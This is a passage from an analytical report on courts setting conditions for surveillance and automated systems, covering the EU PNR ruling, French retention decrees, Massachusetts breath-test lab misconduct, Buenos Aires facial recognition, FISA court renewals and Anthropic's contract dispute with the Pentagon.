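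The access rule fills the gap that decided the SyRI case. A passenger must be able to understand the criteria and programs well enough to decide whether to sue, but does not necessarily get to see them during the administrative procedure. If the case reaches court, the judge must be allowed to see them, as must the passenger unless state security is at stake. The commentary *A Directive altered beyond recognition* interprets the judgment as also appearing to require that authorities notify people whom the system has flagged. Without notice, few of them would know they had anything to challenge.

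One of the privacy safeguards may make the criteria harder to test. The directive let the units keep records for five years, but the judges cut this to six months for passengers with no apparent link to terrorism or serious crime. The European Commission had defended the longer period partly because the units needed old data to test new criteria and to find rare or seasonal patterns. South Wales Police had the same problem after deleting the data that could have shown whether its cameras were biased. A unit can still record how many matches its staff discard, but after six months it can no longer test new criteria on most of the original bookings.

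The CJEU set out what the directive required and left national authorities and courts to apply it, without examining any country's criteria. The Commission's review found that four governments had already failed to correctly adopt the directive's ban on discriminatory criteria, though all had required human review. Almost three years after the judgment, *Implementation of the PNR Directive in light of the CJEU judgment* (2025), from the EDPB, the board of Europe's data protection authorities, was still setting out the limits that national laws had to respect.

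### When a threat justifies watching everyone

The directive lets governments also screen passengers on flights within the EU, but the CJEU ruled that a country may screen all such flights only if it has solid grounds to believe it faces a terrorist threat that is "genuine and present or foreseeable". The measure must be temporary, though the government may extend it if the threat persists. Without such a threat, the country may screen only selected routes or airports and must regularly check whether the reasons for choosing them still hold.

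The judges took this test from an earlier case on phone and internet records. French law required telecom companies to keep details of their customers' communications for a year, such as whom they had called, when and from where, but not what they said. The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net and others challenged the rules. In *Joined Cases C-511/18, C-512/18 and C-520/18*, decided in October 2020, the CJEU held that governments could not require this as a routine precaution against crime. A government may order it for a limited time if the country faces a serious threat to national security that is genuine and present or foreseeable. The order must be open to effective review by a court, or by an independent body whose decisions are binding. The reviewer must verify that the threat exists and that the government is respecting the conditions and safeguards.

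This is a condition-based authorization with a necessity condition, since permission to collect the records is supposed to end when the threat does. The rule has two weaknesses. First, it requires that review be available but doesn't require a judge to approve each order, so an order that nobody challenges may never be independently checked. Second, it is hard to prove that a threat is not even "foreseeable". The CJEU distinguishes foreseeable threats from the general and permanent risk of serious crime, but a terrorist threat that lasts a decade begins to resemble a permanent risk.

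### France's yearly decrees

The case then returned to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, which ruled on April 21, 2021. The government had asked it to disregard the European judgment, arguing that the CJEU had exceeded its powers. The court refused, but it let the general collection of records continue because it found that the threat was real. It pointed to six terrorist attacks that had killed seven people in 2020 and two plots foiled in early 2021. It also cited foreign espionage and the growing activity of extremist groups.

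The judges examined the facts as they stood in April 2021. They also found French law defective because it did not require the government to reassess the threat periodically, and gave the government six months to correct this. A law passed that July allows the prime minister to order the retention of records by decree for up to a year, and to renew the order if the conditions for it still hold.

The first decree followed in October 2021. By October 2024, three prime ministers had issued four consecutive decrees, each on the basis that France faced a serious and present threat. Requiring renewal has some value because the order expires if the government does nothing, whereas Wisconsin's permission to use COMPAS has no end date. Each decree also gives opponents a new decision to challenge.

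The procedure does little, however, to test the facts. The French decrees assert the threat without setting out the evidence for it. They name no level of danger below which collection would stop, and no independent body has to approve them before they take effect. The U.S. Congress renewed Washington's rent control in much the same way, by declaring that the emergency still existed. By contrast, a special court in the United States has to approve one large surveillance program every year.

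Each renewal in the unbroken series may have been justified. An Islamist attacker murdered a teacher in Arras in October 2023, the month of the third decree, and it would have been hard to argue then that the threat had gone. But the reasons accepted in 2021 would continue to apply until terrorism, espionage and extremism had all receded. A more demanding procedure would require the government to give a court current evidence on each threat, and to explain why it still needed records on everyone when records on suspects, or on people in particular areas, might be enough.

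The government has another reason to keep renewing. The Conseil d'État had allowed investigators of serious crime to obtain data that companies were holding because of the threat to national security. In April 2022, in a case about the Irish police, the CJEU rejected this kind of reuse. If a government can use emergency data for everyday police work, it loses a valuable source of evidence when it admits that the emergency is over. Banning the reuse makes the government more likely to reassess the threat honestly.

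### Trade secrets before a judge

The owner of a private scoring system may have a legitimate reason to keep it secret, but *SyRI* shows that a judge can say little about a model that nobody will disclose. The CJEU offered a solution in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet indicated a poor credit risk. The customer asked how the agency had reached that result. The information it provided indicated a good credit rating, which did not explain the refusal.

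The EU's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The judges held that the agency had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the customer's data. A complex formula would not be enough because most people could not understand it. It might help to say how different data would have changed the result, for example that a customer with one fewer missed payment would have passed.

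If a company objects that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interest against the customer's and decides how much the customer may see. Austrian law had generally excluded access when it would endanger a business secret, but the judges held that a country may not fix the balance between those interests in advance for every case.

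This procedure is more flexible than the choice Idaho faced, where the owner of the assessment manual preferred to withdraw its product. A judge could see the full model while the customer received a summary. But the judge reads the model to decide what to disclose, not to certify that it works. Even with the complete formula, the court could not tell how often the agency rejected people who would have paid. It would need the agency's validation results and probably an expert to examine them.

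## Systems suspended until conditions were met: Massachusetts breath tests and Buenos Aires cameras

Courts in Massachusetts and Buenos Aires each suspended a system and set conditions for using it again, whereas in most of the European cases judges set requirements and left others to check whether the system met them. Massachusetts met its conditions about three months after a judge set them. In October 2026, four and a half years after the first suspension in Buenos Aires, the two sides there were still discussing how to carry out the required test.

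### What a breath test measures

The Alcotest 9510 is a measuring instrument run by software, not AI. Massachusetts police began using it in June 2011 to test drivers. The driver blows into a chamber, and infrared light passes through the breath. Alcohol absorbs some of the light, so less of it reaches a detector. In simplified form, the software calculates

c = ln(I₀ / I) / (kL)

Here c is the concentration of alcohol, I₀ is the light reaching the detector when the chamber holds no alcohol, and I is the light reaching it through the driver's breath. L is the length of the light's path, and k is how strongly alcohol absorbs the light. The result is in grams of alcohol per 210 liters of breath, which the law treats as equivalent to grams per 100 milliliters of blood. The legal limit is 0.08.

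To calibrate the instrument, a scientist feeds it samples with known amounts of alcohol and checks that the readings match. An instrument that reads 10% too high would report 0.08 for a driver whose true level was 0.073. ANAB's *Scope of Accreditation* (2023), from the body that accredits the state's laboratory, lists an uncertainty of ±0.005 for readings between 0.080 and 0.199, so even a well-calibrated instrument's reading of 0.082 does not rule out a true level below the limit. Calibration also shows only that the instrument was accurate on the day it was checked, not that it stayed accurate until the next check, which in Massachusetts could be a year later.

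Massachusetts judges admitted breath tests without question until June 2015, when the state's highest court ruled on a challenge that drivers had brought in 2013 to the Alcotest 7110. According to Insurance Journal's *Mass. High Court Orders Hearing on Alcotest Breathalyzer's Reliability* (2015), the justices noted that courts had never considered the reliability of the device's source code. They ordered a hearing on questions including whether errors in the code could affect the result. Drivers tested on the newer 9510 then brought a similar challenge, but the main fault turned out to be in the laboratory rather than the software.

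### A sound instrument and a secretive laboratory

The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Commonwealth v. Hallinan* (2023) describes how the Office of Alcohol Testing, a four-scientist unit of the state police laboratory, certified each breath-test instrument every year. Until September 2014, the office had no written procedure. Scientists ticked boxes on a worksheet and learned the method by "word of mouth around the lab". If an instrument failed, they set it aside and retested it later, sending it to the manufacturer only if it failed twice.

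The courts combined about 600 drivers' cases under the name *Commonwealth v. Ananias* and paused thousands of others. Judge Robert Brennan heard expert evidence over ten days and ruled in February 2017. He found that the Alcotest 9510 could produce reliable results, but that the laboratory's method of certifying it before September 15, 2014, did not ensure reliable results. He excluded results from instruments certified before then unless prosecutors could prove that the particular instrument had been properly calibrated. He admitted later results because the laboratory by then had a written protocol.

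Brennan had ordered the state to hand over every certification worksheet since 2011, and the laboratory claimed it had. In August 2017, a laboratory employee's testimony in one driver's case revealed failed worksheets that the defense had never seen. A public records request turned up hundreds more. The two sides later agreed that the laboratory had intentionally withheld 432 worksheets.

| | Worksheets | Failed | Share failed |
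|---|---|---|---|
| Given to the court | 1,976 | 11 | 0.6% |
| Including those withheld | 2,408 | 443 | 18% |

The share of failures was about 33 times what the judge and the experts had been able to see. An instrument had to pass before police could use it, so this does not mean that 18% of drivers got a wrong result. The supervising scientist, Melissa O'Meara, argued that the failures were irrelevant for that reason. But an instrument that fails, sits idle and then passes may have an intermittent fault. If an instrument fails after a year in service, its readings from the previous months are in doubt. Nobody could investigate either possibility without the worksheets that recorded the failures.

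After a six-week investigation, the state's public safety office reported that the laboratory had a history of disregarding court orders and withholding evidence that could have helped defendants. In October 2017 the secretary of public safety ordered the laboratory to get accredited within a year and to train its staff on what they must disclose.

### Seven conditions

In 2018 the two sides agreed to extend the period of exclusion and let Brennan decide when it should end. The state proposed August 31, 2017, the day the defendants received the missing worksheets. The defendants wanted to wait until ANAB, an independent body, had accredited the laboratory by checking its methods and records against ISO/IEC 17025, an international standard for testing and calibration laboratories. In January 2019 Brennan chose a middle course and set seven conditions. The Massachusetts District Court's *Commonwealth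 v. Ananias* (2019) records when the state met each of them.

| Condition | Met in 2019 |
|---|---|
| Apply for accreditation, with a substantial likelihood of success | February 28 |
| Publish the application on an online portal | March 8 |
| Make the accreditation requirements available there | April 18 |
| Adopt rules on disclosing evidence, including evidence that helps defendants | April 5 |
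| Publish those rules | April 5 |
| Train all staff on them | March 1 and 28 |
| Publish the training materials | March 15 and April 4 |

Most of these conditions could be checked by looking for a document on the portal. The first was harder to check. ANAB's favorable assessment came only in June, and the laboratory then kept it from both sides' lawyers for almost a month, which Judge Brennan said inspired "little confidence". He nevertheless accepted the state's argument that an application that succeeded must have been likely to succeed when the laboratory filed it. He could apply that reasoning only after ANAB had given its answer.

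On July 29, 2019, he found that the state had met all seven conditions by April 18, and he admitted results from instruments certified on or after that date. The state had asked him to go by the date of the driver's test instead, which would have readmitted results from instruments certified under the old system, even though certification was the step that had gone wrong. The April 18 date had little to do with accuracy. It was the day the laboratory posted information about ANAB's requirements with a link to buy the document, although the condition had been that people could view the manual on the portal.

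None of the conditions set a maximum measurement error or failure rate. Brennan left accuracy to ANAB, which granted accreditation on June 13, 2019. Accreditation has to be renewed, which provided some continuing review. ANAB's *Scope of Accreditation* (2025) gives September 30, 2026, as the certificate's expiry date. But the 2019 order did not require judges to exclude results again if accreditation lapsed, and it did not require a new hearing if the software changed. The laboratory began installing new firmware in October 2022.

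### What about the people already convicted?

Conditions for restarting a system do not help people convicted on its earlier results. Police stopped Lindsay Hallinan at a checkpoint in October 2013, and an Alcotest 9510 measured 0.23, nearly three times the limit. Her lawyer thought the case was unwinnable, so she admitted to sufficient facts, which courts treat much like a guilty plea. She later asked to withdraw the admission. Brennan refused because Hallinan had never requested the laboratory's records and so could not connect its misconduct to her case.

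In April 2023 the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court reversed him. The state had notified about 27,000 people whose cases involved the instrument, and the justices thought it wrong to make each of them prove misconduct that was entirely the government's fault. They created a conclusive presumption, so the state may not dispute that egregious misconduct occurred in every case with a test between June 1, 2011, and April 18, 2019. Courts must also exclude the breath result from any new trial.

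The justices did not cancel the convictions, because prosecutors can also prove drunk driving with other evidence, such as an officer's observations. A defendant must still show a reasonable probability that they would not have pleaded guilty without the breath result. Hallinan could, because her lawyer said that juries tend to acquit when there is no breath test and no accident. In the Massachusetts Appeals Court's *Commonwealth v. Amber Ivy* (2024), a woman with a reading of 0.14 received the same presumption but still had to meet this requirement. The 27,000 defendants therefore have to go back to court one by one to challenge their convictions, in some cases more than a decade later.

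### Cameras in Buenos Aires

The city of Buenos Aires started using live facial recognition in April 2019 to find fugitives. The system took identity numbers from a national list of wanted people, fetched the matching photos from the national identity registry and searched for those faces through the city's cameras. The rules allowed it to search only for people wanted by a court.

The Observatorio de Derecho Informático Argentino (ODIA), a digital rights group, sued in 2020, and the human rights organization CELS joined the case. In a memo cited by CELS, the city said the system had led to 1,648 people being brought before the courts and 141 being stopped by mistake. On these figures, about 1 in 13 people stopped had no warrant against them. The city blamed mistakes in the list and in court paperwork, and said there had been no false positives since it adjusted the system in September 2019.

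The city's explanation may be right for some cases, but it is a weak defense. Biometric Update's *Buenos Aires' controversial facial recognition network remains in limbo* reports that Guillermo Ibarrola spent a week in prison because a suspect had the same name. If a warrant is attached to the wrong person's photo, more accurate software will identify that innocent person more reliably. A limit on the software's false positive rate would not prevent this, so a performance condition needs to cover the watchlist as well.

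The city also told the court that the system could not recognize anyone who was not on the list of fugitives, but the court's examination of the records suggested otherwise. According to Amnesty International's *Sensing the Surveillance State* (2026), the city had retrieved biometric data from the registry about ten million times, although the list never exceeded about 40,000 people. Some of those retrievals may have served other police work, since the city's agreement with the registry was broader. But an analysis found that someone had loaded 15,459 people who were not on the list into the camera system. El Marplatense's *La Justicia detectó el uso irregular de datos biométricos en CABA* reports that the city had accessed the data of politicians, judges and journalists, among others.

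Judge Roberto Gallardo suspended the system in April 2022, but the city had already stopped using it, so the order changed little at first. In September another judge, Elena Liberatori, ruled that the city had implemented the system unconstitutionally. The law required a special commission of the city legislature to monitor video surveillance and gave the city's ombudsman a role in auditing it, but these controls were not working. She ruled that the system could not return until they were.

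### The appeal court's terms

In April 2023 the appeal court upheld her ruling and added to it. The orders in the Cámara de Apelaciones en lo CATyRC's *O.D.I.A. y otros contra GCBA* (2023) set three conditions for a restart:

- The oversight bodies must exist and function properly.
- Those bodies must investigate and test the software to find out whether it affects people differently according to their personal characteristics. The city, or someone it considers suitable, must help them.
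- The city must explain the system and its rules to residents through neighborhood security forums, and the officials in charge must respond to their comments.

News reports, including Biometric Update's *Buenos Aires's facial recognition system to be examined by court*, also list a privacy impact assessment. The claimants had complained that the city never carried one out, but the appeal court's final orders do not name it separately.

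In the second condition, the court went further than the ruling in *Bridges* by naming who must test for bias and keeping the cameras off until they have done so. But it left out most of what a tester needs to know, including the type of test, which characteristics to compare and how large a difference would be acceptable. It also assigned the test to bodies that the city had to set up properly under the first condition, so testing could not start until then.

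The judges refused to declare facial recognition itself unconstitutional. They said such a ruling would be premature because the city had never run the system with all the legal safeguards in place. They added that if the city ran out of fugitives, or if someone found a less restrictive way to catch them, a court could then assess whether the system was still necessary. *Chastleton*, the Washington rent case, relied on the same idea, but here the judges said in advance that they would be willing to reconsider.

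### Arguing about the audit

The city and the civil society groups could not agree on how to test the software. In February 2024 a court kept the system suspended and told them to agree on an institutional framework, a budget and a method. One proposal was a black-box audit, in which testers feed in faces and record the results without examining the software. The groups objected that this was not enough for a system the state uses on the public.

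A black-box audit could work well for the question the appeal court had asked. Testers can compare error rates between demographic groups without seeing any code, as Britain's National Physical Laboratory did for London's police. The main difficulty is that they need many faces. By the rule of three, testers would need about 30,000 faces from a group, with no false matches, to show with 95% confidence that the software wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 people in that group. But the civil society groups were right that such a test would miss the worst abuse in this case. Testers would have had to inspect the logs to find the 15,459 unauthorized entries in the watchlist.

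The city proposed to switch the system on and audit it in operation. That would have given the most realistic results, but it would have exposed the public to the system's errors while testers looked for them. The proposal failed because the court had prohibited any use until the controls were in place.

The supplier was another obstacle. The city had bought only a license for the software and told the court that the developer would not reveal the source code. *Controles al reconocimiento facial* (Abel, 2026) reports that about a year earlier the contractor had said it could not provide any data, because it too only had a license for another company's product. JURIST's *Amnesty International decries Argentina's expanding AI surveillance as tool of social control* reports that the legislature's oversight commission was still not in place and that the ombudsman, who also had an oversight role,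 had never filed the required reports.

The system was still suspended when Amnesty International finished its 2026 report. In October, Abel reported that the suspension had been lifted on condition that the system could be audited, but that the type of audit was still under discussion. By that account, the city could not yet lawfully run the system. The city was also planning to change suppliers and to have judges request each addition to the watchlist, which would directly address the unauthorized entries. But a new supplier would mean new software, so an audit of the old product would be little help in estimating the new software's error rates.

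### Why one set of conditions could be checked

| | Massachusetts | Buenos Aires |
|---|---|---|
| Outside standard | ISO/IEC 17025 | None specified |
| Tester | ANAB, an established accreditation body | Oversight bodies that were not working |
| Access to records | Online portal, including failed worksheets | Supplier could not or would not open the software |
| Who had to act | Mainly the laboratory | City, legislature, ombudsman and supplier |

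Access to records mattered most in Massachusetts. In 2017 Brennan heard ten days of evidence, including experts on both sides, but accepted every result after September 2014 without knowing that hundreds of calibrations had failed. An outside standard would not have helped him if the laboratory had also hidden its failures from the accreditor. That is why many of his 2019 conditions concerned disclosure rather than measurement.

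The last row of the table explains much of the delay in Buenos Aires. The Massachusetts laboratory could meet nearly every condition by itself, and prosecutors had a strong reason to make sure it did, because they wanted their evidence back. The city of Buenos Aires also wanted its cameras back, but it could not order the legislature to appoint a commission or force a software company to disclose its code. It could have required access for auditors in the original contract, when it could still choose among suppliers.

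### Were the judges running the agencies?

The city argued in court that whether to use facial recognition was a political choice for elected officials, not judges. According to La Nación's *Reconocimiento facial* (2022), the city's security minister, Marcelo D'Alessandro, accused Gallardo of putting himself at the service of politics. That July the city's highest court removed Gallardo from the case.

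The appeal court took the concern seriously, quoting a warning from Argentina's Supreme Court against a "dictatorship" of the judiciary and saying that judges may not substitute their own technical judgment for that of elected bodies. Its main answer was that it was enforcing controls that the city's own legislature had enacted. This is convincing for the oversight commission but less so for the test for unequal effects, which the judges based on Argentina's general human rights obligations. Once the parties disagreed about the audit, a court ended up supervising a dispute over methods and budgets, much as Judge Winmill had in Idaho.

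Brennan had a stronger answer, because deciding which evidence to admit is part of a judge's ordinary work. He did not order the laboratory to meet his seven conditions, and if it had ignored them all, the only consequence would have been that its results stayed inadmissible. He never told the scientists how to calibrate an instrument, and the state's secretary of public safety had already demanded accreditation.

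Both suspensions did some harm. Some drunk drivers probably avoided conviction because prosecutors had lost their best evidence, and the cameras in Buenos Aires had helped police find people wanted for murder. That harm is easier to justify if the operator has a realistic way to end the suspension. If nobody can carry out the required test, the conditions amount to a ban, which the Argentine judges had said they had no legal basis to impose.

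## Yearly re-approval by the US surveillance court

The judges in Massachusetts and Buenos Aires had to suspend a system before they could set terms for its return. Some American surveillance programs need no suspension, because their legal permission expires and officials must ask a judge to renew it. These programs are automated searches of phone and internet traffic rather than AI, but each permission depends on how a large and changing software system behaves, and the judge learns about that from the agency running it.

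### How a certification works

Congress created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court in 1978 to rule on government requests to spy on particular people. In 2008 it added Section 702 to the court's governing law, which let agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a court order for each target. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) describes the main steps:

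1. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence adopt rules on whom agencies may target, what they may keep and share about Americans, and how they may search the data.
2. They submit the rules to the court with a sworn certification that the rules comply with the law.
3. A judge reviews them, normally within 30 days, though the court can extend this.
4. The judge approves the program for up to a year or orders the government to correct its defects.

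The proceedings are secret and usually one-sided. The judge can question officials and hold hearings, but nobody represents the people under surveillance. The government often publishes the court's important opinions months later, with parts blacked out. But unlike France's yearly decrees, a certification takes effect only if a judge finds the program lawful, so the government bears the burden of proof.

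Starting in May 2006, a separate program collected Americans' phone records. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the court had to re-approve it about every 90 days.

### The alert list

Under the phone-records program, the National Security Agency (NSA) received records of calls every day, but not the content of the calls. Nearly all the records concerned people who were not under investigation. The court allowed this on the condition that analysts search the records only with a phone number, or similar identifier, that they had specific reasons to link to a terrorist group.

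The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order* of March 2, 2009, by Judge Reggie Walton, describes how the NSA broke this condition every day. The agency kept an "alert list" of identifiers that interested its counterterrorism analysts, and software compared the whole list with the incoming records. In January 2009, only 1,935 of the 17,835 identifiers on the list (11%) met the court's standard.

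In its first report to the court, in August 2006, the NSA had instead described a list of 3,980 numbers that all either met the standard or had a direct link to a number that did. It repeated this description in later reports, through about ten renewals. The lawyer who drafted the first report had asked colleagues to make sure everything in it was true, but nobody corrected it. The government later admitted that "there was no single person who had a complete technical understanding" of the system.

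The NSA also said that some staff thought the court's rule covered only "archived" data. Walton wrote that this "strains credulity", because the NSA could then have avoided the rule by choosing where to store the records.

He was equally doubtful about the agency's fixes. In April 2008, 31 analysts had searched the records without realizing it, using 2,373 foreign identifiers that nobody had checked against the standard. The NSA retrained them and changed the software so that analysts had to switch on access deliberately. Two analysts then searched with another 280 unchecked identifiers. In a related case, the NSA had discovered that a filter meant to prevent excessive collection had not worked in the six months since the agency activated a site. Walton concluded that the safeguard for phone records had "never functioned effectively".

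The program's necessity also looked uncertain. In nearly three years, it had produced 275 reports to the FBI, and the government cited three preliminary investigations that followed. Walton did not think opening a preliminary investigation was significant in itself, and he ordered the government to justify the program's value. But he let the collection continue because officials had repeatedly said it was vital to national security.

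Walton stopped routine access, so the NSA now needed the court's permission for each intelligence search, except in an emergency that threatened someone's life. To regain regular access, it had to review the whole system and provide a sworn statement that its technical fixes had been tested and worked. This was more demanding than Judge Brennan's conditions for the Massachusetts laboratory, most of which had required documents and training, but the evidence would still come from the government. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Primary Order* (2009) shows that in July the government still had to ask permission to use specific identifiers. By October 30, the court was again allowing authorized analysts to search the records, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

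### How bundled messages defeated a filter

Two years later the court found a similar problem in the Section 702 program. The NSA collected messages using selectors, such as a foreign target's email address. About 91% of the internet communications came from internet companies. The rest came from "upstream" collection, in which NSA devices searched traffic as it crossed the internet. These devices also picked up messages "about" a target, in which two other people mentioned the target's address.

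The law prohibited the NSA from intentionally collecting a message if it knew at the time that everyone involved was in the United States. The court had approved upstream collection on the understanding that technical filters would keep out these wholly domestic messages, apart from "theoretically possible" cases.

On May 2, 2011, less than two weeks after applying for renewal, the government told the court that the devices captured whole internet "transactions". A transaction may contain one message or several, as when a webmail service sends a user a page showing several emails. If any part of a transaction mentioned a selector, the devices collected all of it. They could not separate the messages or determine where each one's sender and recipients were.

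Single messages could also get past the filter. An email travels in several legs, and the routing information for each leg identifies only the computers at its two ends. So a message between two Americans could look international if it passed through a foreign server. The NSA had been collecting transactions since before the court first approved the program in 2008.

### Ten bundles in a sample of 50,440

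According to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion* of October 3, 2011, by Judge John Bates, the court then sent the government two rounds of written questions. In July it told officials it still had serious doubts about whether it could approve the collection. At that point the government maintained that the NSA had never found a wholly domestic message in its upstream data.

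Nobody could read millions of transactions, so NSA staff examined a random sample by hand. The government needed the judge's approval, and its written answers had not persuaded him, though the opinion does not record a formal order to examine the sample.

| | Number |
|---|---|
| Upstream transactions, January to June 2011 | more than 13.25 million |
| Transactions in the random sample | 50,440 |
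| Bundles in the sample | 5,081 |
| Bundles with at least one wholly domestic message | 10 |
| Bundles that staff could not classify | 224 |

Scaling up the ten confirmed cases gives about 2,600 bundles in six months. Because ten is a small number, chance could make this estimate much too high or too low, and the NSA gave a range of 996 to 4,965. Bates converted this to a yearly range of roughly 2,000 to 10,000 bundles.

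There were 22 times as many unclassified bundles as confirmed cases. A larger sample would have narrowed the range for the confirmed cases, but it would not have shown where the people in the unclassified bundles were. The NSA asked Bates to presume that none of these bundles contained a wholly domestic message. He accepted only that few did.

The estimate for single messages was weaker still. Staff had stopped examining a transaction once they saw it held only one message. When the court asked about these transactions, the NSA reviewed the matter but gave no estimate, saying only that the rate should be no higher than for bundles. Bates therefore applied the bundle rate of 10 in 5,081, or about 0.2%, to roughly 11.9 million single messages. This gave about 23,000 wholly domestic messages in six months, or 46,000 a year.

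He treated 46,000 as the most the NSA might be collecting, but the figure did not account for sampling error. The same method would give nearly 90,000 if it used the top of the NSA's range for bundles. The largest part of the total thus depended on an untested assurance from the NSA.

This imprecision mattered little to the result, because even the lowest estimate disproved the court's earlier belief that domestic messages would get through only in theory. The court would have needed better data to set a numerical limit. Bates also warned that the sample could not predict what the NSA would collect in the future, because internet companies constantly change their services and protocols. The filter's performance could therefore drift even if the NSA never changed the filter itself.

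### What the judge refused to approve

The government argued that it collected domestic messages unintentionally, because its filter had failed. Bates rejected this argument, since the devices were working as designed and the NSA now knew what they collected. But he still approved the targeting rules, because the law prohibited collecting a message only if the NSA knew at that moment that it was domestic. The NSA's devices could not identify any particular message as domestic.

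Bates wrote that the NSA had in practice "circumvented the spirit" of the law. A condition worded this way gives an operator little reason to build a better detector, because better information would put more of its conduct under the ban.

Bates ruled against the government on storage instead. The NSA had proposed to keep most bundles for at least five years without marking them. An analyst who wanted to use one message would check that message and could ignore the rest. Bates suggested alternatives, such as giving access only to specially trained staff, marking the bundles or deleting them sooner. He did not require any of them, but held that the government had "failed to demonstrate" a reasonable balance because it had not fully explored its options.

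He also found that collecting the bundles and handling them in this way violated the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. The government pointed out that the affected messages were a small share of about 26.5 million upstream transactions a year. Bates replied that tens of thousands of protected messages was a very large number in absolute terms. The English judges in *Bridges*, by contrast, rejected the argument that scanning many other people gave the intrusion more weight.

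Bates gave the government a choice between correcting the defects within 30 days and no longer collecting the bundles in question, those in which the person using the account was not known to be a target. It submitted new rules on October 31. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's second *Memorandum Opinion* lists three main changes:

- The NSA would move the bundles most likely to contain Americans' messages into a restricted database, open only to trained analysts.
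- Before using a message from any bundle, an analyst had to check whether it was domestic and whether it involved a target, and record the answers.
- The NSA would delete upstream data after two years instead of five, unless it met the rules for keeping it longer.

The judge approved the new rules on November 30, 2011, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The rules limited the harm after collection, but domestic messages could still get through the filter.

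These safeguards also failed. The surveillance blog emptywheel reports that the NSA discovered it had been violating the 2011 terms and spent five months looking for an adequate solution without finding one. In 2017 it gave up "about" collection, and Judge Rosemary Collyer approved narrower rules. The agency lost part of a program because it could not meet the conditions, which is how a condition-based authorization is supposed to work. But this took six years, and the yearly renewals in between had not exposed the violations.

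### What the expiry dates achieved

Renewal forced the government to describe its systems regularly in writing, so when the truth about the alert list came out, Walton could compare it with years of earlier reports. It also gave the judge leverage. The government wanted Bates's approval, so he got a sample of 50,440 transactions within about three months of the first disclosure. By contrast, the prison service in *Ewert* had no permission that would expire if it never finished its promised review.

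However, renewal alone did not uncover either fault. The 2009 problem emerged after Justice Department lawyers attended a briefing at the NSA on January 9, about four weeks after a judge had renewed the program. The U.S. government (2009) told the court that the lawyers emailed the NSA the same day to check whether they had understood the alert list correctly. In 2011 the court again depended on a letter from the government. Bates complained that this was the third time in less than three years that the government had disclosed a substantial misrepresentation about a major collection program.

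Even then, he had to take much of the government's account on trust. He accepted that the NSA could not avoid collecting bundles, and he cited the legal presumption that officials do their duty properly. He had no independent engineers to inspect the devices the way inspectors later examined the Dutch probation software.

A 2015 law lets the court appoint independent advisers, including technical experts. A 2024 law made appointing an adviser the normal practice in Section 702 reviews, although a judge may decide against it. The court's judges are still lawyers, unlike the technically qualified judges on some specialist tribunals. An adviser might have asked in 2006 how numbers were chosen for the alert list. But the NSA's own staff did not fully understand the system, so the adviser might also have needed access to the software to get a correct answer.

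An expiry date also has little force if the system keeps running while the court decides. In 2011 the government twice asked for more time, pointing out that collection could lawfully continue during the review. The NSA therefore kept collecting bundles for at least five months after telling the court about them. The intelligence it would otherwise have lost may have justified this, but the government had little to lose from the delay. Suspending only the disputed part of a program would put more pressure on the agency while leaving the rest in use.

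### A repealed law and a secret ruling

The latest dispute is again about software that searched data in a way the rules' drafters had not anticipated. A 2024 law required FBI agents to record their reasons for searching Section 702 data about Americans and to get approval first. According to the Brennan Center, Justice Department officials learned in August 2024 that the FBI had a "filtering" tool whose searches nobody counted or tracked. Nextgov's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026) explains that users could pick a case number from a menu and see messages from people in contact with foreign targets. The department decided that this was a new search of the raw data, not just a way to sort results, and the FBI switched the tool off.

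The court renewed the program in March 2025. It did so again on March 17, 2026, but objected to filter tools that agencies had built for searching the data, according to a New York Times report cited by The American Prospect (2026). Senator Ron Wyden, who has read the ruling, told colleagues that it describes "serious abuses" affecting Americans' rights (Wyden, 2026).

Section 702 expired on June 12, 2026, after Congress failed to extend it. Collection continued because existing court orders remain valid until they expire, and the March order lasts a year. Congress had set an end date to force itself to reconsider the program, but the court's approval gave the government about nine more months to collect. The Congressional Research Service explained that once the order expires, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target unless Congress passes a new law.

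In its own documents, the administration promises a review for release within 180 days of a ruling, a period that ended on September 13. VPNLab's *Senators* (2026) reports that in October two senators demanded an explanation for the delay. On October 29, Laperruque argued in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* (2026) that the continued secrecy was itself illegal. Until the government publishes the ruling, outsiders cannot check what the judge found wrong with the filters, or whether the judge made the renewal depend on fixing them.

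## Two courts on the same AI model: Anthropic and the Pentagon

The surveillance court had to rely on the NSA to explain the NSA's own software. In 2026 two other American courts reviewed the Pentagon's claims about an AI model it had bought, and Anthropic, the company that built the model, was in court to answer them. The Pentagon (the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War) had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. In August a federal judge in California set aside one designation. In September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other.

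### Two limits in a contract

American intelligence and defense agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose AI model, since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began to use Claude Gov, a version for national security work. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California explains that Anthropic limited the military's use of the model only by contract. The company had no technical means to enforce the limits and could not see what the military asked the model to do. By January 2026 the terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

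Both limits depended partly on technical claims. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. He also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended if it were used for mass surveillance. In effect, Anthropic was saying that its own product did not perform well enough for either use.

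The Pentagon had approved Claude with the limits in place. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million. That fall, during talks about a wider deployment, the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two.

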